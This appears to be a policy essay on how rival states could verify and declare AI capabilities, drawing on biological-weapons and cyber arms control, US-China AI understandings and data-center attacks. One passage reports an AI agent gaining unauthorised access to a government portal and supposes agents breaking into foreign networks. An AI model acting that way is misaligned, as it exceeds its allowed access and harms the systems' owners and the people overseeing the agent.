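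The talks required consensus, so one government could stop them. CBW Events (2025), which reports on the convention's meetings, notes that several delegates wanted to continue.

### The working group in 2026

In 2022 members created a working group that put verification back on the agenda. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of August delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the group's draft report. They had formally agreed on the whole section about confidence-building measures. But any state can withdraw its agreement to any paragraph until all states adopt the full report.

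Delegates still disagreed about whether verification measures should be legally binding and whether the new bodies would have to decide by consensus. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes controls on transfers of materials and technology as deeply contested. Russia has also pressed for a new form on military biological work abroad. Several experts interviewed by Shearer and colleagues thought this proposal was politically motivated, and some feared it would cast suspicion on legitimate help for poorer countries.

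The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December. As it opened, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to agree on the report that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. If they do, the report will go to a review conference in 2027. The draft mainly provides for another working group to discuss verification.

### Do models behave like pathogens?

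A model's weights resemble a seed culture, the small sample from which a laboratory grows a large batch. Both are easy to hide and copy, but weights are harder to contain because they can travel over a network and every copy is exact. A pathogen has to travel physically, and it can mutate or become less virulent as people regrow it. Laboratories can now build some viruses from a published genetic sequence, which narrows this difference. The origins of a leading model are easier to trace, because it exists only if one of a few developers trained it on a great many chips, whereas anthrax occurs naturally in soil in many countries.

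Laboratories and data centers are much less alike. A weapons programme can grow bacteria in tanks like those in a brewery, using nutrients that many companies sell. Running AI on a large scale takes chips that only a handful of companies make, and so much electricity and cooling that satellites can detect it. The closest thing Iraq's programme had to AI chips was growth medium. It was cheap and had ordinary uses, but inspectors could still use the purchase records, so records of chip sales should provide far better evidence.

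A declaration of data centers could therefore include figures that a rival can check, such as the number of chips of each model and electrical power, whereas Form A consists mostly of descriptions. Sites too small for satellites to find would lack this advantage and would be about as hard to monitor as a biological laboratory.

Skilled staff matter for both biological weapons and AI, but at different stages. Someone who steals a seed culture still has to grow it, dry it and spread it as particles small enough to inhale, all of which take practical experience. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, it used a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. With AI, much of the developers' skill ends up in the weights, so a thief needs engineers to run the model but not the researchers who built it. A rival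 would therefore learn more from staff numbers about who could build the next model than about who could use the current one.

Staff who defected also revealed a great deal about the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, which supports Baker and colleagues' case for whistleblower programmes and interviews in AI verification. But Pasechnik defected about 15 years after Biopreparat began, and AI changes too quickly for a rival to wait that long.

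An honest "civilian" label would reassure a rival less about a data center than about a vaccine plant. Biopreparat had to pose as a civilian organisation because its real work was illegal. Most data centers are commercial, and an army can openly rent space in one because no treaty bans military AI in general. A data center can also switch to military use faster. Its operator only has to load a different model, while staff at a vaccine plant would have to clean the equipment, bring in a pathogen and learn to handle it safely.

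A government reading another state's declaration under the Biological Weapons Convention at least knows which activities the convention forbids. States exchanging similar declarations about AI would have no agreed prohibitions to judge them against unless they first decided which uses to ban.

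## What do statements of doctrine, safety practice and intended use add?

Rivals have agreed on almost no prohibitions for AI, but some have begun to tell each other how they mean to use it. A verified count of tanks or chips shows the worst a rival could do, and a statement of doctrine adds what it says it plans to do. Unlike a count of chips, a promise that people will decide whether to fire nuclear weapons means the same after chips become ten times as fast, though the government that made it can drop it overnight.

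States exchanged such statements about their armed forces long before AI. Under the Vienna Document, each state describes its defence policy, force plans and military budget every year, and other states can ask for explanations. Senior officers have also met at seminars to compare doctrines. At the first, in Vienna in early 1990, military chiefs from NATO and the Warsaw Pact explained to each other how they expected to fight.

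Statements of doctrine were most useful when readers could compare them with counts of military forces. In May 1987 the Warsaw Pact declared that its doctrine was purely defensive, but NATO could see thousands of Soviet tanks in East Germany, in units organised to attack. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev promised to withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe and cut Soviet forces there by 5,000 tanks, reductions that NATO could check. A statement of AI doctrine is harder to check this way, because a data center looks the same from outside whether its agents are defending networks or attacking them.

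Of these declarations, budgets are the closest to a countable inventory. The UN has asked governments since 1981 to report their military spending, and states could add a line for AI. The Pentagon's budget request for 2026 listed $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. A rival could track that figure from year to year, but it may omit secret programmes listed under other headings, and it would exclude spending by private companies, which paid for most of the research behind the best models.

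### Cyber operations, where nobody counts anything

A state's ability to break into computer networks depends on skilled people, software and knowledge of unrepaired flaws. No government declares these things, partly because a flaw becomes useless once others learn of it and fix it. Negotiators therefore left capability out and had states exchange policies, vocabulary and contact details instead. An AI model, unlike a software flaw, works just as well after its owner declares it.

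The OSCE adopted eleven voluntary cyber measures in 2013 and added five in 2016. Ioana Puscas of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) lists many of them in a 2024 study, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. States share their strategies, name a contact, report software flaws and their remedies, and consult each other when they might misread an incident. Their experts meet at least three times a year. Each state also lists and defines its own technical terms, because the states have no agreed vocabulary.

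UN members have agreed on similar measures. They encourage each other to explain how they classify incidents by scale and seriousness. In 2024 they opened a worldwide directory of contacts, which more than 100 states joined within about a year. UN staff test the directory by sending messages that the contacts have to answer.

That test shows that somebody answers, but there is much less evidence that these measures have prevented a conflict. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centers that handle their nuclear notifications for cyber incidents too. In October 2016 the Obama administration used this channel to warn Moscow about interfering in the presidential election. American officials later found no sign that hackers had changed any votes, but it is unclear whether the warning had anything to do with that.

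Promises about conduct have a mixed record. In 2015 government experts from 20 countries, including Russia, China and the United States, agreed that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. On 23 December that year, the UN General Assembly called on all members to follow the experts' report. That day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

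A promise that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in September 2015 may have done slightly better. They agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. The following year, the security company FireEye found far fewer break-ins by groups based in China, but the decline had begun in 2014, before the promise. By late 2018, American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking it.

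Puscas reports that experts at UNIDIR consider self-reporting essential in cyber because outsiders can hardly monitor cyber activity, and that delegates at a UNIDIR workshop thought regional measures had worked well. Participants in such processes are likely to approve of them, so this is weak evidence that rivals fear each other less.

### How delegates rated measures for AI

Puscas divides confidence-building measures into actions states take and actions they promise to avoid. The first group includes transparency measures, such as exchanging information, giving notice of activities and hosting visits, and cooperation through contact points, consultations and training. Promises of restraint are rarer in multilateral agreements, though the Vienna Document has some, such as limits on how often a state may hold very large exercises.

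UNIDIR tested ten possible AI measures on government delegates from every UN regional group at a closed workshop in May 2024. The delegates scored 16 ways of carrying out the measures from 1 to 4, once for how politically acceptable each would be and once for how much good it would do. The table shows seven of the 16.

| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
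| Publish good practice in testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for particular high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish an outline of how the state reviews the legality of AI weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Start a new international forum on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Set up a UN expert group on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

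The most acceptable option was a national strategy, which a government writes itself and which commits it to very little. Agreed principles for high-risk uses, which could include promises not to use AI in certain ways, scored highest for impact but were less acceptable. Military talks scored well on both impact and acceptability, presumably because officers can discuss a dangerous scenario without promising anything. The two new bodies were the least acceptable, and Puscas suggests some states may fear duplicating existing work or overstretching small delegations.

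The survey can't support fine distinctions. UNIDIR did not publish the number of respondents or their countries, and Puscas warns that a larger group might have answered differently. If there were 20 delegates, an average would move by 0.1 if two of them raised their scores by one point. It also matters whether any respondents came from the United States, China or Russia, because a measure that most governments find acceptable may be unacceptable to the few that have the strongest AI.

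None of the 16 options involves a state declaring a quantity. Delegates rated the acceptability of publishing an outline of their own legal reviews at 3.0, below the 3.3 they gave to paying to train other countries' reviewers. Puscas suggests that states may be reluctant to share information about their own procedures. If so, they would probably be even more reluctant to share a list of their chips.

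### What Washington and Beijing have said

In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 states have endorsed. These states promise to review the legality of AI weapons, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train the operators, test the systems throughout their working lives, and be able to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. They also promise to release "appropriate information" about how they do this, but each state can decide what counts as appropriate. Neither China nor Russia has endorsed the declaration. The first version, from February 2023, also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other states endorsed that November left this out.

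The nuclear promise came up again in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. Both governments reported that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither explained what counts as control, so it is unclear whether a president is in control if they make the decision within six minutes of an AI-generated warning, with a response recommended by AI.

Donald Trump and Xi reached two understandings in autumn 2026. The table compares how each side described them with the accounts from 2024.

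| Date | American account | Chinese account | AI figures announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | None |
| September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", to meet next "by November", and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", to meet next "in November", and a channel for "AI incidents" | None |
| November 2026 | People should take part in military decisions that use AI | Xi said both countries should ensure that AI stays under human control | None |

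The American and Chinese texts from September, quoted side by side in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical except in what they call AI. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, and the White House said that both countries had agreed to use the term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The official Chinese text, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The difference may be harmless, but most researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any person. If an ordinary coding agent broke into a foreign hospital's network, lawyers could dispute whether that was an "SI incident".

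Xinhua's text gives the value of the planned tariff cuts ($30 billion) and the number of giant pandas going to Atlanta (two), but no figures for chips, data centers, models or anything else to do with AI. It also announces that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on preventing crises "as soon as possible". Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the AI channel or what each side would tell the other.

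The Chinese and American accounts also differ slightly in emphasis. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The White House text's passage on AI mentions only "risks and benefits". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) quotes a Beijing analyst, Wang Zichen, who thinks the new working-level contacts could make relations more durable than a friendship between two leaders would.

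The gap was wider after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American account of the understanding on television the next day, as Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. In one version, people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If an officer launched a swarm of drones that then chose its own targets, that would satisfy the second version but not the first.

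The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention military decisions or whether the dialogue promised for November had taken place. It reports only Xi's remark that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. The remark expresses what Xi wants, but it isn't an agreement.

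Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) the same day, reaffirming that nuclear war must never be fought and promising talks on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration doesn't mention AI, though it would have been an obvious place to repeat the 2024 promise and have Russia join it.

The 2024 promise therefore seems more useful than the broader 2026 one, even though it covers a single decision. Both governments published it in matching words, so each can hold the other to it. China has not confirmed the American version of the 2026 understanding. Neither side has explained how that understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

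A test from a 2013 UN report on outer space, reproduced by Puscas, shows what is missing. For each measure, states should be able to say who carries it out, what they do and when, and who can confirm that it was done. To pass this test, the two governments would have to define a major operation, list the steps that need a person's approval, and keep records of each approval. They would also have to decide how much attention counts as involvement, since an officer who approves 300 targets in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each.

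### Reporting on safety practice

AI companies publish much more than armies do about how they test and control their models. In 2023 the G7 agreed on a code of conduct for advanced AI through its Hiroshima AI Process, and in February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework to go with it. Organisations answer a long questionnaire about how they identify risks, protect their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft but no Chinese developer.

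The OECD doesn't verify the answers, but a shared questionnaire makes it easier to compare companies and notice when one has skipped a question. Companies' own safety frameworks go further because they contain commitments about particular models. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu AI of China, promised to publish such frameworks by February 2025, and about a dozen companies had done so around the deadline. The table shows how much an outsider can check.

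| What a company reports | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| It has a written safety policy | Whether the policy is public, and what changed between versions |
| It tests each model before release | Whether a test report appeared with the model, and whether similar tests give similar results |
| Independent experts examined a model | Whether those experts confirm it and could publish freely |
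| It protects its weights from theft | Very little, unless a theft becomes public |
| It will stop if a model becomes too dangerous | Nothing until that happens |

So readers can mostly check only whether documents exist, unless they can use the model themselves and check the substance. Some laws now put pressure on developers. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state fine them for not following it.

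Armies publish less, but they do publish some policy. A Pentagon directive, last revised in 2023, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before developers build them and again before troops use them. A Chinese officer can read the procedure, including the exemptions, but can't see whether a given review took place or what the reviewers found. The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not require a person to approve each shot. A rival who read only Bessent's remarks might expect a stricter rule.

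### Are these statements worth anything?

The usual objection is that states can easily make promises they don't intend to keep. In 1982 the Soviet Union promised never to use nuclear weapons first. After the Cold War, German officials opened East German military archives and found records of exercises in which Warsaw Pact forces used nuclear weapons early in a war. A state planning a surprise attack with AI would likewise have good reason to sign a declaration on responsible use beforehand. Issuing a statement of doctrine also takes much less time and money than acquiring chips.

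One reply is that a statement creates a standard for later conduct. Google signed the Seoul commitments, then released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published a report on its safety tests only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its promise. Google maintained that it was keeping its commitments, but the accusation depended on its having made them. Puscas reports a similar effect among states, which have reacted sternly when a government abandoned a long-standing voluntary practice. Such reactions didn't bring Russia back to the Vienna Document, though. A standard also has to be precise enough that someone can tell when a state has broken it.

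Analysts can also compare statements with other evidence. Suppose a government promises that a person will approve every strike, then signs a contract for drones designed to pick their own targets after losing radio contact. A rival that finds the contract can ask how those drones are consistent with the promise. Contradictions between statements can be informative too. In the interview where Bessent described the understanding on military AI, he also argued that American laboratories had to stay ahead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. An analyst in Beijing would reasonably conclude that Washington might accept a rule about people in command but would resist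 limits on development.

Statements are probably most valuable when they correct a mistaken fear. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders were worried about an imminent attack by the United States. General Mark Milley, the most senior American military officer, called his Chinese counterpart to say that no attack was coming. It is uncertain how far the call calmed anyone in Beijing. The assurance was true and easy to give, but an attacker would have said the same, so the conditions that make a signal credible matter a great deal.

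AI will probably create more occasions for such calls. ChinaTechNews.com mentions that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June 2026. If an American company's agent did that to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack. Washington could use the incident channel to name the company, explain the error and promise to shut the agent down. Beijing could check part of this itself, because Chinese network staff would know within hours if the break-in continued after Washington had declared it over.

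## When does disclosure calm a rival, and when does it alarm one?

Chinese officials could believe an American promise to stop a break-in because they would soon find out if it was false. Most false statements about AI are harder to detect, which limits how much true statements can reassure a rival.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a state is hiding a large cluster of AI chips (the numbers here are invented). The state declares that it has no such cluster. A state that was hiding one would declare the same, so the chance stays at 20 percent. The rival then searches with a method that would find a large hidden cluster 70 percent of the time and never gives a false alarm. It finds nothing. Among 100 states in this position, 20 would have a hidden cluster, and the search would miss 6 of them. It would also find nothing in the 80 honest states. The chance that this state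 is hiding a cluster is therefore 6 in 86, or 7 percent. In general,

new chance = p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

where p is the chance before the search and d is the chance of finding a cluster that exists.

Small clusters are much harder to find. If d is only 10 percent, an empty search lowers the chance from 20 percent to 18. A declaration therefore reassures roughly in proportion to how likely a lie is to be caught. The rival could repeat the weak search, but even if the searches were independent, it would need about eleven in all to reach 7 percent.

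A weak search can also alarm a rival for no good reason. Suppose it wrongly flags 5 percent of honest states. Among the same 100 states, it would flag 2 of the 20 with small hidden clusters and 4 of the 80 without, so two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

### Why an innocent state might refuse inspection

A state could raise d by letting inspectors in, but few do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model of two states. One can secretly try to build a weapon, and the other can respond by attacking or by building up its own forces. Both would be better off with a deal in which the first state stays unarmed and receives concessions. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the first state will keep the deal if

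(λ + d × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds before the other side can react, and d is the chance that monitors catch an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the cheating state loses if the deal collapses, G is what it would gain from the weapon, and k is the cost of trying. Monitoring must be closer when a state can arm faster. For example, if S = 10, G = 60 and k = 1, monitors must be able to catch at least 44 percent of attempts that haven't yet succeeded when λ is 10 percent, and at least 76 percent when λ is 15 percent.

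Openness also has an upper limit, because the monitoring state has to prefer keeping the deal to using what its inspectors have learned, for example to plan an attack. If catching cheating requires more access than this limit allows, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, because states could allow more inspections.

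Iraq in the 1990s is their clearest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons also ran his personal security. The CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

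The belief calculation shows how large that mistake could be. If the initial chance of guilt is again 20 percent and 90 percent of guilty states refuse inspection, a rival that thinks only 10 percent of innocent states would refuse will conclude from a refusal that the chance of guilt is 69 percent. If 60 percent of innocent states would in fact refuse for their own reasons, the correct figure is 27 percent.

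States can be as reluctant to reveal weakness as strength. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections of its armed forces because they would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". British ministers feared that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it. The naval treaties avoided this problem because spies and newspapers could track battleship construction without inspectors.

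Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower access. American officials had devised a sensor that could distinguish banned missiles from permitted ones as they left one factory, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

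Coe and Vaynman studied Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War. These settings include arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. They studied only some of the negotiations, so this figure is not the share of spending that the trade-off caused, but it does make the problem look common.

Two of the model's assumptions fit AI poorly. The first is that everyone learns at once when a state has succeeded in arming, because the state gains by showing its new power. A state with an AI system that is very good at hacking might gain more by keeping quiet, so monitors would have to detect successful attempts as well as failed ones. The second is that the inspected state gets concessions. A state that only exchanges data, with no limits on either side, gets little beyond the other side's data, so it will probably tolerate less exposure.

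### Can a rival tell military AI from civilian AI?

How much access inspectors need, and how much they learn by accident, depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares weapons technologies on two features. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses, judging by the technology's physical appearance, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it. The second is integration, or how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors of a widely used technology are more likely to learn about other weapons and products.

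| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections |
| Many uses | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none | Cyber weapons, recent drones, anti-satellite weapons: no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right cell the "dead zone". They studied 29 episodes and judged that 23 strongly supported their theory. They scored the episodes themselves, and politics also affected the outcomes, but the pattern is clear enough to take seriously.

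A technology can move to a different cell when its military and civilian versions become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the Soviet Union launched satellites and tested missiles with the same rockets from the same sites, so the United States wanted inspections at both military and civilian sites before it would agree to freeze missile numbers. Moscow refused the inspections. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open launch pads. American officials could now tell them apart, so they stopped asking for inspections.

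Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Any difference between a military and a civilian system would be hidden in the code, and a state that showed the code to foreigners might expose many other weapons and products. Their argument is convincing for finished models but less so for chips and data centers. Their study left out the means of production and components such as microprocessors. They note that most of the excluded technologies would have fallen in the dead zone and that no agreement limits them, but also that states had little to gain from limiting them. The lack of a treaty on ordinary microprocessors is therefore weak evidence about AI chips.

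If states declare all their chips, inspectors also don't have to decide which ones are military, which is the hardest question. Such a declaration would probably fall between the nuclear cell and the dead zone. Inspectors can count chips without reading code, but they could learn more by accident than at a nuclear plant, because a data center serves far more kinds of customers. States could make military AI easier to recognise by keeping it in separate buildings, as they did with missiles in silos, but those buildings would be obvious targets in a war.

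### Lists of sites as lists of targets

By early August 2026 Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centers in the Gulf region, according to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). One was Iranian. Iran hit an Amazon site in Bahrain a second time on 21 July because, it said, Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence. Some customers lost data permanently (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). Amazon's damaged sites in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reports that at the end of November the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council threatened further attacks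 if American strikes resumed.

Iran found these places without a declaration. Early in the war, its Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology targets. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of Stargate UAE, a giant AI campus under construction near Abu Dhabi. An attacker would therefore learn little from a declaration of well-known commercial sites. A declaration would matter more if it covered a secret military site, or if it showed which hall an army uses or which substation supplies it. Inspectors could check a chip count without publishing either detail.

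Some strategists want rivals to be able to attack each other's AI projects. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that no great power would let another gain sole control of superintelligent AI. A state that tried could expect its rivals to hack the project or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centers. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and expected the threat of sabotage to discourage states from trying.

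Deterrence of this kind requires red lines that rivals can monitor, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than the three proposers acknowledge. *Refining MAIM*, from the American AI-safety institute MIRI, also argues that sabotage may not reliably stop progress.

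Good declarations could make such a system less dangerous. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the rival would order sabotage if it thought the chance of a hidden cluster was above 10 percent. The strong search would lower the chance to 7 percent and so prevent an attack on an innocent state. The weak search would leave the chance at 18 percent, so the rival would still order sabotage, and the declaration would have given it a list of sites to attack.

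Fear of attack may also make declarations harder to check. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the UAE plans to replace its single 26-square-kilometre Stargate campus with smaller sites around the country. Officials were considering putting some of them underground and the most sensitive military computing inside mountains. Reuters relied on six unnamed people and couldn't establish whether anyone had approved the plan. If other governments did the same, they would replace clusters that a rival can find fairly reliably with ones that it usually can't.

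The Gulf attacks are weaker evidence about deterrence by sabotage because Iran was trying to cause economic pain and hit services that the American military used, not to stop a particular AI project. Even an attack meant to stop a project might not succeed, because the developer can keep copies of the weights elsewhere.

### What inspectors could take home

Inspectors may also learn how to build what they are checking. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspections for industrial espionage. But they also saw that inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack, by letting it confirm that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb.

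A similar bargain over AI could be riskier. If an inspector learned a method that made training three times as efficient, the inspector's country could use 100,000 chips to train a model that had previously needed 300,000. A rival that learned a missile's design would still need a factory to build it, but it could use a training method on chips it already has. Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence from the public for fear of helping commercial competitors, and a state would have more to fear from a military rival.

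The risk depends on what inspectors have to see. A government might accept a chip count but refuse to show its training code and data. That refusal wouldn't be strong evidence that it was hiding a dangerous model, because an honest government would have the same reason to refuse.

### Does revealing a lead speed up the other side?

Better verification also makes alarming disclosures more convincing. If inspectors confirm that a state is far ahead, its rival can no longer hope that the claim was exaggerated. Coe and Vaynman cite research finding that a state may hide its military strength, even at the risk of war, because an opponent that knew of it would prepare countermeasures. The reaction could be severe with AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the sabotage proposal, predicts that powerful countries would treat a rival with sole access to superintelligence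 as an imminent threat to their existence.

But a rival may fear that a state's lead is bigger than it is, and then disclosing the truth could slow a race. In the late 1950s, many American officials believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In June 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers. By September, after new satellite photographs, the estimate was 10 to 25. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, so the correction didn't end the build-up. In 1967, however, defence secretary Robert McNamara said the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known Soviet plans more accurately.

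The same facts worried Moscow. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official announced that the United States was well ahead. A year later the Soviet Union was installing missiles in Cuba, and many historians think Nikita Khrushchev was partly trying to make up for the weakness Washington had exposed.

Disclosure can also be dangerous when it shows the leader that its lead is narrow. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which teams can develop AI faster by taking less care. When the teams know each other's abilities, the smaller the leader's lead, the less care it takes. They found that more information about rivals generally raised the risk of disaster. Their model is very simple, with no treaties and no chance for the teams to agree to slow down together. Still, if two governments learned that one was four months ahead, when both had assumed twelve, the one behind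 might stop panicking while the one ahead decided to hurry.
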